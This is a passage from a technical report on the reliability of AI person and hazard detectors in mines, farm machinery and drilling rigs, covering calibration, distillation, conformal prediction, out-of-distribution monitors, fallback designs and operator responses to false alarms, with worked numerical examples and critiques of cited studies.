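The wording of reports can also be misleading. SafetyNow's *Driverless Tractor Safety Fatality File* reproduces a news story about a "driverless" tractor that killed a 73-year-old man in Kansas. The tractor was an Allis-Chalmers 190, a manually driven model from decades ago, so it had probably rolled or driven off with nobody at the wheel. Someone searching accident records for "driverless" could mistake this for a death caused by an autonomous machine.

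Injury records also leave out most of what an engineer needs to judge a detector. They don't include how many hours autonomous tractors have worked, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. They also omit near misses, false stops and cases where a remote reviewer restarted a tractor by mistake. Manufacturers could log the stops and restarts, but as in a mine, nothing is logged when the detector misses a person.

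## Confidence scores when conditions change

A score threshold that works in one tunnel may not work in another. In a dustier tunnel, a score of 0.9 can mean something different, and the same threshold can miss far more people, even though the detector's parameters haven't changed.

### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

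P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the model's confidence. No finite test can check every value of p, so evaluators sort the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc_m is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf_m is their average confidence.

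Suppose the loader's detector makes 1,000 detections. In one bin, 800 detections have an average score of 0.95 and 760 are real people, so confidence and accuracy agree. In another bin, 200 detections have an average score of 0.60 but only 90 are real people, so accuracy is 0.45 and the gap is 0.15. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, which looks small even though the scores near the threshold are 0.15 too high on average.

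A well-calibrated detector can still be useless. If one frame in 10,000 shows a person, a model that gives every frame a score of 0.0001 is perfectly calibrated but never detects anyone. And when evaluators calculate expected calibration error (ECE) only from the detections a model returns, they leave out the people it missed.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence. In their experiments, larger networks had more capacity to do this and were worse calibrated.

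In later experiments, model size is a less reliable guide to overconfidence. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured seven sizes of language model and found an ECE of 0.4% to 0.6% for each. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, a large image classifier's average confidence was within half a percentage point of its accuracy, while a network with 2.6 million parameters, trained without a teacher, was at least 10 points overconfident. Small size therefore doesn't protect a detector from overconfidence.

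### Temperature scaling

The usual correction uses the same temperature T as distillation, but after training. Engineers leave the model's parameters alone and divide its logits by T before turning them into scores. For a detector with a single logit z for "person", the score becomes

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence scores by dividing its logits by a constant, T. Developers choose the T that best fits the correct labels on a held-out part of the training data, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes. A detection with a logit of 2.94 gets a score of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.81 at T = 2. If 81% of detections with that logit are real, T = 2 is the right correction for them.

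Guo and colleagues found this one-number correction surprisingly effective on most datasets. But they assumed that the training data, the data used to choose the temperature T, and the test data all came from the same distribution. Suppose that in a second mine, only 60% of detections with a logit of 2.94 are real. The corrected score would still be 0.81, and lowering it to 0.60 would require a temperature of about 7. Nobody could discover this mismatch without labelled pictures from the second mine.

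A change in how often the hazard occurs also makes calibrated scores wrong. Suppose a detector is well calibrated on the staged pictures from the earlier example, where one frame in ten shows a person, and is then used on the road, where one in 10,000 does. If people and empty tunnel otherwise look the same as before, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a person by (1/9,999) / (1/9), or about 0.0009. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 on the staged pictures. On the road the odds are about 0.017 to 1, so fewer than 2% of frames with that score show a person.

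No temperature can correct this, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number leaves it positive, so the score stays above 0.5. An older method, Platt scaling, can correct it because it also adds a constant to the logit. To set that constant, the mine's operator has to know roughly how often people appear on the road.

For the same reason, temperature scaling doesn't help a detector find more people at a threshold of 0.5. The half-hidden miner with a score of 0.42 would score 0.46 at T = 2 and still be missed.

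In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several calibration methods on increasingly altered data. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but became less reliable as the data changed more. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better on the altered data, but five networks need about five times the computation of one, which may be too much for the loader's computer.

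### The same threshold at two sites

The numbers in this example are invented. At site A, the logits for real people follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The mine wants to miss at most 5% of people, so it sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, at 0.355. A logit of 0.355 corresponds to a confidence score of about 0.59 on the scale from 0 to 1.

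At site B, dust lowers the mean to 1 and leaves the spread unchanged. The share of people below the threshold is now

Φ(0.355 − 1) = Φ(−0.645) ≈ 26%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The detector misses five times as many people, and its output contains no warning, because a frame with a missed person produces the same result as an empty one.

Site B could get back to a 5% miss rate by lowering the threshold to −0.645, but this would cause more false alarms. If the logits for empty frames have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 at both sites, the share of empty frames that cause a false alarm would rise from 0.9% to 8.8%. Dust has made people look more like background, so moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

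Stored scores could reveal the change over time, because the average logit for detected people would fall from about 2.1 at site A to 1.4 at site B. However, false alarms would be mixed in with the real detections, and collecting enough detections could take weeks on a quiet road.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

A mine that distils a large detector into a smaller one can keep the large detector's threshold only if a score of 0.8 means the same thing from both models. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* tested this on pictures in 100 classes, using four teacher networks and a small student network. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy after ordinary distillation, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence.

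| Teacher | Teacher's gap | Student's gap |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | −0.3 | +3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | +1.2 | +4.7 |
| ResNet152V2 | +6.2 | +6.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | −2.9 | −3.1 |

The students of the overconfident ResNet152V2 and the underconfident ConvNeXt-Tiny had almost the same calibration gaps as their teachers, but the students of the two best-calibrated teachers were moderately overconfident. All four students were still much better calibrated than the same network trained without a teacher.

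A weak teacher can make a student's calibration worse. On ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the student of a weak teacher had an ECE of 0.194, compared with a reported 0.127 for a student with no teacher. The 0.127 figure must be wrong, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.159 for that student. The harm may therefore be smaller than the published figures suggest.

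Overconfidence also carried over from teacher to student in a test on language models. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, used algebra problems with five possible answers. The 7-billion-parameter teacher had an average confidence of 74.5% but got 44.7% of the answers right. Its 86-million-parameter student had an average confidence of 48% and got 26.6% right.

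Brown and Russell then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from the teacher's internal signals. The probe was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate. A student that learned from the probe's probabilities was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate, which cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from about 21 points to 6. Guessing would give 20% accuracy, so even this better-calibrated student had learned little algebra and was hardly more useful for solving the problems.

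A student model's calibration also depends on the form of its teacher's output. Busbridge and colleagues trained students with 198 million parameters to predict the next word, starting from well-calibrated teachers. Students that learned from all the teacher's probabilities were well calibrated, but those that learned only from its top answer were overconfident, and longer training made this worse.

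A person detector trained on a larger "teacher" model's output could also become overconfident. If the teacher gives blurred shapes a 70% chance of being a person and the mine saves only the label "person", the smaller "student" model learns to label such shapes with near certainty, even though only 70% of them are people. Saving the teacher's full scores takes more storage but lets the student learn the 70% figure.

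A well-calibrated teacher may also produce a more accurate student. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 17 teachers into two kinds of student. The teachers' calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, compared with 68% and 56% for the teachers' accuracy. The teachers differed in other ways too, so this correlation doesn't prove that calibration was the cause. Softening the teachers' scores with a temperature improved ordinary distillation between similar networks by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, which suggests a real but small effect.

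Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher*, went further and retrained the teacher to be less certain about difficult examples. They also reduced its confidence in wrong answers before passing those answers to the student. They then measured ECE on only the student's wrong answers, where accuracy is zero and ECE therefore equals the student's average confidence. On a task with 77 classes of banking questions, it was 0.277, compared with 0.747 to 0.858 for three other distillation methods.

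This student also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than an ordinary student did (an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.83), which suggests that its low figure doesn't come simply from being unsure about everything. On a task with only four classes, its confidence in wrong answers was 0.801, no better than the best of the other methods. The researchers expect little benefit with two classes, which is close to the case of a detector that separates people from background. They have not tested the method under real-world distribution shift.

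None of these experiments used mine images or object detectors to measure the student's calibration. Still, the results give mine operators good reason to check the teacher's calibration before distillation and to set the student's temperature and threshold using the student's own scores.

### Conformal prediction

Unlike temperature scaling, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, but it returns a set of possible answers instead of one. The engineer chooses an error rate α, such as 10%, and the set contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α.

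The method needs n labelled pictures that played no part in training. For each one, the software calculates how poorly the correct label y fits the model's output for the picture x:

s(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

It sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the k-th, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new picture, it returns every label whose value of s is no higher than this limit.

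With 99 pictures and α = 10%, k is 90. If the 90th value corresponds to a probability of 0.30, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. For the half-hidden miner, the model gives "person" 0.42 and "clear" 0.58, so the set contains both. A mine could sound the alarm whenever the set contains "person", as it does here.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the order of the pictures carries no information. If someone shuffled the new picture in with the 99 labelled ones, their statistics would not show which was new. The new picture's value of s is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds for any model, including an inaccurate one.

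This argument fails under distribution shift. If the labelled pictures come from clear tunnels and the new picture comes from a dusty one, the new picture's s is more likely to rank near the top. In the two-site example, with many labelled pictures of people from site A and α = 5%, conformal prediction would set almost the same threshold, about 0.355. It would cover 95% of people at site A but only 74% at site B, although the nominal coverage would still be 95%.

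The assumption can fail within one mine, too. A set of 99 neighbouring video frames may show the same two miners in the same place, and next week's frames won't be interchangeable with them. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version of the method that keeps adjusting the limit as errors occur. This version needs the correct answers during use, but on a loader nobody records the people the detector missed.

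Even when conditions don't change, the coverage guarantee holds only on average over all pictures. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show a person, a system that always returns "clear" is right in 99% of them, so it meets a 95% coverage target while missing every person. Calibrating only on pictures of people solves that problem, but coverage is still averaged over postures. It could be 96% for people who are standing and 50% for people lying on the ground.

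The mine could set a separate limit for people lying down. For 95% coverage, it would need at least 19 labelled examples, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the method has to include "person" in every set. With exactly 19, the example that fits worst sets the limit, so one unusual picture could cause many false alarms.

Compressed models can meet the coverage guarantee and still be of little use. In *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026) removed half the prunable parameters from a language model that sorts text into 14 categories. Four pruned versions all reached about 90% coverage, but they returned an average of 8.6 to 11.2 of the 14 labels, and their top answer was right only 30% to 37% of the time. An equivalent detector on a loader would return "person or clear" for most frames and sound the alarm almost constantly.

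Shihab and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping parameters that strongly affect the conformal scores. With one pruning method, the average prediction set shrank from 10.1 labels to 8.6. With another, it shrank from 11.2 to 9.0, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points. They explain that the guarantee applies only if engineers finish the pruned model before using the calibration data. A mine that prunes its detector after calibrating it has to calibrate again with new pictures.

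According to Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, small models in general tend to produce large, uninformative sets. One remedy in the thesis is to let the small model handle a case only when its answer is likely to match a large model's, and send the rest to the large model. This could work for fixed cameras connected to a server, but not for a loader that loses its network connection underground.

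### Adjusting the temperature to each picture

If a single temperature fails when conditions change, software could choose a new one for every picture. Mao, Wu and colleagues tried this on a small self-driving car on an indoor track about 20 metres long (*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, 2026). A network used each camera picture to estimate the chance that the car would still be close to the centre of the track up to 50 frames later.

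An autoencoder trained on normal driving measured how unusual each picture was, on a scale ρ from 0 to 1. A second measure, δ, covered unusual steering and motion. The temperature then rose with both:

T_eff = T × exp(w_ρ ρ + w_δ δ)

The weights w_ρ and w_δ came from normal driving data and artificially altered recordings. If T and w_ρ are 1 and δ is 0, a normal picture (ρ = 0) with a score of 0.95 keeps that score. A very unusual picture (ρ = 1) has a temperature of 2.72, which lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.75. The method also averages the network's output over each picture and eight slightly altered copies.

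Mao and colleagues tested it under four disturbances that were not in the altered recordings: darkness, blur, faulty steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. The table gives the average ECE.

| Method | ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.274 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling | 0.218 |
| Best earlier method | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered copies only | 0.162 |
| New method without the averaging | 0.142 |
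| New method | 0.116 |

The full method reduced the error by 37% compared with the best earlier method. Without the averaging, which the earlier method didn't use, the reduction was 23%. The motion measure δ made no difference to the average error, because a car with faulty steering soon drifts to places where the camera picture also looks unusual.

An ECE of 0.116 is still large. In darkness it was 0.165, down from 0.365. The method assumes that two pictures with the same score and the same ρ are equally risky, whatever made them unusual. It may also fail for disturbances more severe than those in its training data. A test with one small car indoors can't show how well the method would work in mud or dust underground.

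The network's AUROC for telling safe situations from unsafe ones fell from 0.944 in normal conditions to 0.676 in darkness. Temperature scaling makes the confidence scores reflect this uncertainty but adds no information about the track.

On the loader, the effect would depend on the threshold, because a higher temperature pulls every score towards 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, a temperature of 2.72 would raise the score of a dim figure in mist from 0.05 to 0.25 and set off the alarm. With site A's threshold of 0.59, the same temperature would lower another miner's score from 0.70 to 0.58, and the detector would miss someone it had previously found.

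## Recognizing unfamiliar inputs and falling back to a safe state

A mine can leave the detector's scores as they are and add a monitor, which separately checks whether the detector can be trusted at that moment. If the monitor flags a frame as out of distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data, the loader switches to a fallback, such as slowing down. In published tests, the best monitors catch most wrong detections, but monitors are much less reliable at catching cases where the detector has missed a person.

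### Three measures of unfamiliarity

The simplest monitor uses the detector's own output. It takes the highest class probability for each detection,

c(x) = max_k p_k(x)

and flags the detection if c is below a threshold. This needs almost no extra computation, but it fails when the detector is confidently wrong. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, show a detector that had never learned the class "giraffe" labelling a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96.

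A distance monitor uses the network's internal features instead. It compares the features z of a detection with the average features μ_k of each class in the training data:

d² = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. DeepAnomaly, the grass-field detector, used a simpler version that treated each feature separately. The distance monitor flagged the giraffe because its features were far from those of any known class. But it did not flag a zebra, whose features were too similar to a horse's. In a mine, a hanging jacket could pass as a person for the same reason.

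An autoencoder flags inputs that it reconstructs poorly. For an input with n values x_j and reconstructed values x̂_j, the error is

L(x) = (1/n) Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)²

Training makes an autoencoder's reconstruction error small for normal data, but does not guarantee that it will be large for other inputs. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that the error can be zero even for inputs far from all the training data.

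Suppose two pressure gauges on a well always agree and normally read between 180 and 220 bar. An autoencoder that compresses both readings into one number may learn only that they are equal. If both rise to 400 bar, the autoencoder can reconstruct the readings perfectly and raise no alarm, while a simple pressure limit would catch the problem.

### How many errors the monitors miss

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on detectors trained to recognize 20 everyday classes, such as horses and sofas. The test pictures contained only other objects, so every detection in them was wrong. Each monitor's threshold was set to give a 5% false-alarm rate, meaning that it flagged 5% of detections in familiar pictures.

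The table shows the share of wrong detections that the monitors missed when the unknown objects resembled known classes, the way a fox resembles a dog. GEN is a confidence measure that uses all the class probabilities instead of only the highest.

| Detector | Highest probability | GEN | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3% | 44.8% | 95.9% |
| YOLOv8 | 64.0% | 65.0% | not reported |
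| RT-DETR | 21.7% | 97.7% | 10.8% |

The distance monitor was the best of the three for RT-DETR and the worst for Faster R-CNN. A mine that replaces its detector therefore has to test the monitor again, even if the monitor's method stays the same. The monitor's performance also depends on the detector's training data. When RT-DETR was trained on road scenes and tested on pictures that looked very different, the distance monitor missed at most 5% of the detector's errors.

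These rates exclude objects that the detector missed. With YOLOv8 and GEN, the monitor flagged 16.5% of the unknown objects and accepted 27.2% as known classes. The other 56% had no matching detection, so the monitor never checked them.

A single threshold can also work very differently for near and distant objects. Lee and colleagues aimed to flag 5% of familiar detections in road scenes, but the actual rate ranged from 0% to 36.6%, depending on the size of the rectangle and whether it touched the edge of the picture. They then compared each rectangle only with familiar ones of similar size and edge contact, which narrowed the range to 2.6% to 5.8% and cut the share of missed errors from 38.8% to 19.1%.

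Lee and colleagues used an older collection of test pictures. Montoya and colleagues had found that this collection contained people and other objects the detectors were trained to recognize. Some correct detections therefore counted as errors, so the true miss rate may be lower than reported.

### Noticing a missed person

A detector can miss a person even in a familiar picture. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested monitors on YOLOv8 with everyday pictures. Each monitor rejected the pictures it rated as risky. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. With three standard out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it still found only 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the pictures that were not rejected.

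The paper's own monitor raised this figure to 84.5%. It compares YOLOv8's features with those of DINO, a general vision model, and rejects the picture if the two disagree. The monitor was trained on pictures labelled by whether YOLOv8 had detected everyone in them.

In rain, snow and fog the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six kinds of unfamiliar picture, including cartoons and sketches, recall rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims about 85% recall on unfamiliar pictures too, which contradicts its results. The monitor also has to run DINO, which has 86 million parameters, alongside the detector, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure the delay this adds.

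A monitor sensitive enough to catch most errors can also raise many false alarms. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used the internal signals of a road vehicle's lidar detector over several frames to predict whether the detector had missed a road user ahead. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, their best monitor also flagged 75.9% of the frames without one. When set to catch only half of the frames with a miss, it flagged 23.9% of those without one.

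The detector's highest confidence score was worse than guessing at identifying frames with a missed object. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because such frames tend to contain more objects, and the detector usually gives one of the others a high score. On the loader, a high score for one clearly visible miner could likewise hide the failure to detect another.

### Switching to a conventional backup

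Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety functions, describes several ways to build a system that stays safe when its model fails. In one, a monitor watches the model and switches to a backup that doesn't use AI. The backup can be a conventional controller, or it can cut the power.

On the loader, the monitor might flag frames full of mist and limit the vehicle to walking pace. The mine could also fit a magnetic proximity system like those on continuous mining machines. This system works in mist as long as the miner has its wearable device on.

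The monitor can't switch to the safe state at every flagged frame. At 25 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means more than one false alarm per second. Requiring five flagged frames in a row would cut this to about one false switch every 36 hours if false alarms were independent from frame to frame. In practice, a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next four too, so false switches are likely to be more frequent.

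The monitor can also use AI, but its developers must show that it is sufficiently independent of the model it checks. If both use the same camera, for example, mud on the lens will affect both. According to the clause, simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. A brightness limit, for instance, would accept a well-lit picture of a miner in an unfamiliar posture. A later section covers how much a safety claim can rely on a monitor.

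### Keeping outputs within safe limits

A supervisor lets the model control the machine, but only within limits set by conventional software. Suppose a model chooses the loader's speed v, and a lidar measures the distance d to the nearest object ahead. With a response time t and a braking deceleration a, the supervisor allows only speeds for which

h = d − v t − v² / (2a) ≥ 0

If a loader takes 0.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 2 m/s², it can travel at up to 14.4 km/h when an object is 6 metres away and still stop in time. At 2 metres, the limit is 7.2 km/h. This is an example of a barrier function, a rule that keeps a machine in states from which it can still avoid danger. A fixed speed limit wouldn't do this, because a moving loader needs time to respond.

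The supervisor doesn't need to recognize a person, so it can protect a miner whom the camera model has missed. It still depends on the lidar. Dust can block the laser, and someone lying on the ground may be below the beam, as with the French weeding rover.

According to the clause, simple limits can also be so strict that the limiter, rather than the AI, determines how the system behaves, which removes the benefit of using AI. In a narrow tunnel, a supervisor that treated the side walls as obstacles would keep the loader moving very slowly.

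### Redundant models that fail together

Another design runs several models and combines their answers. Suppose the loader has three detectors that each miss 10% of people, and it brakes if any of them detects someone. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same person only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose all three detectors were trained on the same pictures, none of which showed anyone lying down. If 5% of the people the loader encounters are lying down and all three detectors miss them, the system misses at least 5% of people, or 50 times as many. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once.

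With a majority vote, the system misses a miner whenever two of the three detectors do, even if the third finds them. Even if the detectors' errors were independent, the system would miss 2.8% of people, but it would raise fewer false alarms than a system that brakes when any one detector reports a person.

Systems developed independently can still make the same errors. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, each written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

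Comparing a student model with its teacher is an especially weak way to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If a miner is under a tarpaulin and both models score the chance of a person at 0.1, their agreement is not evidence that the tunnel is clear. Most of their disagreements occur where the student copied the teacher badly.

Clause 10.2 mentions a student–teacher arrangement as one way to build a monitor. Developers would train a simpler network on the main model's output, then use labelled data to predict how far to trust that output. The labels can reveal mistakes that the two models share, but only for the kinds of image in the labelled data.

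The clause recommends that redundant models differ in their development teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. Different sensors are particularly useful on the loader, because dust that hides a miner from the camera doesn't weaken a magnetic field, and a miner who has forgotten the magnetic device is still visible to the camera.

Developers can test redundant networks in simulation to argue that the networks have no common-cause failures, but a simulation can reveal failures only in the conditions that someone included.

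### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback is useful only if the machine can reach a safe state in time. Suppose the loader's brakes slow it by 2 m/s² on level ground, so it stops from 10 km/h in 1.9 metres once the brakes engage. When the loader drives down a ramp with a slope of 1 in 7, gravity cancels about 1.4 m/s² of that braking, and it needs 6.3 metres to stop. A monitor tuned on level ground would trigger the brakes too late on the ramp.

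Stopping on the ramp also creates risks. A loaded vehicle may roll if its parking brake fails. During a fire, a stopped loader could block the miners' way out.

On a drilling rig, stopping the mud pumps can cause a kick, the flow of fluids from the rock into the well that a kick detector is meant to prevent. Friction from the flowing mud adds to the pressure at the bottom of the well. Suppose the mud exerts 500 bar when still and 515 bar when flowing, and the pressure in the rock is 508 bar. With the pumps running, the mud holds back the fluids in the rock. If the detector stops the pumps because a sensor reading looks unfamiliar, the mud pressure drops to 500 bar and a kick can begin.

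Engineers therefore need a separate fallback for each situation. The loader might stop on level ground, but on a ramp it might slow down and continue to a passing bay. On the rig, the system might keep the pumps running and alert the driller. A later section covers how well people take over in these situations.

### Sending doubtful cases to a larger model

A fixed camera connected to a server can send its doubtful cases to a larger model, but a case counts as doubtful only if the small model gives it a middling score.

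Suppose a small detector misses 100 of 1,000 people. It scores 30 of the missed people between 0.2 and 0.5 and the other 70 below 0.2. If the camera sends a larger model only the frames with scores between 0.2 and 0.5, even a perfect larger model can recover only those 30. The small model was confidently wrong about the other 70, so the larger model never receives their frames.

The larger model also adds delay. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) used the large vision model SAM 3 to flag detections of unknown objects. This took about 0.1 seconds per frame on a data-centre processor, not counting the detector or network delay. That is fast enough for a conveyor belt camera connected to a server, but a loader would need a much more powerful computer on board.

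Larger models also make mistakes. In *Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested general vision-language models on 1,250 frames from inspection robots in tunnels, power facilities, metal plants, oil and gas plants, and coal conveyor galleries. Of these frames, 999 were normal and 251 showed a hazard. The models had to describe each scene and choose one of four safety levels.

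Some models, including GPT-5.2, misclassified more than 30% of the normal frames, or about 300. Even if such a model caught all 251 hazards, more than half of its alarms would be false. Hazards are much rarer at real sites, so an even larger share of alarms there would be false. Most false alarms came from glare, reflections, shadows and airborne particles, which also cause problems for small detectors.

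Other models missed people without helmets or gloves. GLM-4.6 mistook coal-handling areas for oil and chemical plants, which have different rules. In the benchmark, for example, missing gloves are a top-level hazard in a chemical plant but a second-level one in a coal gallery. An operator can prevent this error by telling the model which site the camera is in.

Some smaller models were more accurate than larger ones. A version of Qwen3-VL trained to reason step by step was about eight percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version. The models that Liu and colleagues name date from 2025, and more capable ones have appeared since, so these error rates may be out of date.

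Combining sensor readings is another possible weakness. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five language models 60 invented sets of readings. In 20 of them, several readings were high but each was below its own limit. For chemicals with similar effects on the body, safety specialists add up each concentration C_i as a share of its limit L_i:

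E = Σ_i C_i / L_i

Air quality is a cause for concern when the readings, each divided by its limit, add up to more than 1. In one example, carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine dust and organic vapours were each at 80% to 82% of their limits, for a total of 3.23. The models usually listed each reading as within its limit and classified the air as safe. When a single reading exceeded its limit, they detected this at least 97.5% of the time.

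The scores exaggerate the contrast. On whether precautions were necessary, the models scored between 0 and 0.21 for combined exposures and only 0.02 to 0.24 even when one reading was clearly over its limit. Iqbal acknowledges that the scoring was too strict. The scores for recommended actions are more informative. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.77 with one excessive reading to 0.17 with combined exposures, while DeepSeek's fell only from 0.76 to 0.59.

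The four substances don't all affect the body in the same way, so adding them together overstates the danger. The test also used 70 parts per million as the limit for carbon monoxide, although the US legal limit for an eight-hour shift is 50. The example's reading of 56 was too high for a full shift.

The test included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. In any case, a mine doesn't need a language model to add up exposures, because a few lines of conventional code can calculate E and raise an alarm, whatever the model outputs.

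The mine could also look for the small camera model's confident misses by sending a random sample of the frames it marked "clear" to the larger model and having a person check any disagreements. This would be too slow to stop a loader, but it could reveal a posture or type of clothing that the small model keeps missing.

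## How operators respond to model alarms

Overreliance means accepting a system's output, or its silence, despite evidence that should have raised doubt. It can lead a loader driver to brake for a false alarm, or to fail to look because no alarm sounded. But when false alarms are frequent, drivers learn to ignore warnings, including real ones.

### Wrong alarms and false silence

An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Errors of commission usually do little harm on a loader, where braking for a hanging jacket wastes a few seconds. But a driller who believes a false diagnosis and stops the mud pumps could cause a kick.

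Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give the standard account of both errors in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that people stop monitoring an automated system properly when other tasks compete for their attention, and they call this complacency. A loader driver has to steer, watch the load and listen to the radio. Looking for people the detector missed takes attention away from these tasks and almost never finds anyone. Skipping the check usually has no consequences, so the driver skips it more often. Both experts and novices become complacent, and practice alone does not prevent it.

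Errors of commission develop in a similar way. A driller who has checked a model's diagnosis against the gauges fifty times, and found it correct each time, has little reason to check again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people used AI suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took more work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

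People may also expect a detector to do more than it can. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked volunteers from a university participant pool to rate a simulated detector that highlighted people near railway tracks. They were told that the detector could not judge danger, but the people's position relative to the tracks still affected the ratings most. The volunteers were rating pictures, not responding to alarms, but a driver could similarly assume that a detector is better at finding people in the loader's path than people outside it.

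### Why most alarms can be false

On the haulage road described earlier, hazards were so rare that the driver heard about ten false alarms for every real one. Suppose a control room's detector checks short video clips with the same recall (95%) and the same hazard frequency (one in 10,000), but raises a false alarm on 1% of clear clips, ten times the earlier rate. In this illustrative case, the chance that an alarm is real is

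P(hazard | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%

If the detector checks 10,000 clips per shift, the operator gets about 100 false alarms and one real alarm. At two minutes each, reviewing them all takes more than three hours. An operator who silenced every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time.

The detector is even more reliable when it doesn't raise an alarm. Only one in about 198,000 clips without an alarm contains a hazard, so an operator who checked these clips could go for months without finding one. An operator can therefore learn to ignore the detector's alarms while also assuming there is no hazard when it doesn't raise one.

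Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the model miss more hazards. The table shows the effect of raising it by one standard deviation for a million clips, 100 of which show a hazard. The scores of hazardous and clear clips are assumed to follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 95 | 74 |
| Hazards missed | 5 | 26 |
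| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 440 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 14% |

How operators respond to alarms determines which threshold protects more people. If they act on every real alarm, the original threshold is better. If they act on 95% of real alarms at the higher threshold but only 60% at the original one, they act on 70 hazards at the higher threshold and 57 at the original.

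### How people respond to false alarms

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing critical events, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. The resulting false alarms can make operators respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues published laboratory experiments in which about nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real.

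Driving experiments give mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored both highly reliable and less reliable warnings. According to the paper, some simulator studies found that drivers responded less often to systems with more false alarms, while others found similar response rates. One study found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

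The evidence on drivers of heavy equipment comes mainly from trade publications. An article from CURT (2026), an association of companies that commission construction work, describes operators who get hundreds of alerts in a shift and ignore some because identical ones had been false. Occupational Health & Safety (2026) describes a similar problem with proximity sensors that can't distinguish pedestrians from pallets, and recommends AI cameras instead. Neither article reports an experiment. A camera that recognizes people should raise fewer false alarms than a simple proximity sensor, but most of its alarms can still be false if people are rarely in the danger zone.

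### Experiments with process operators and inspectors

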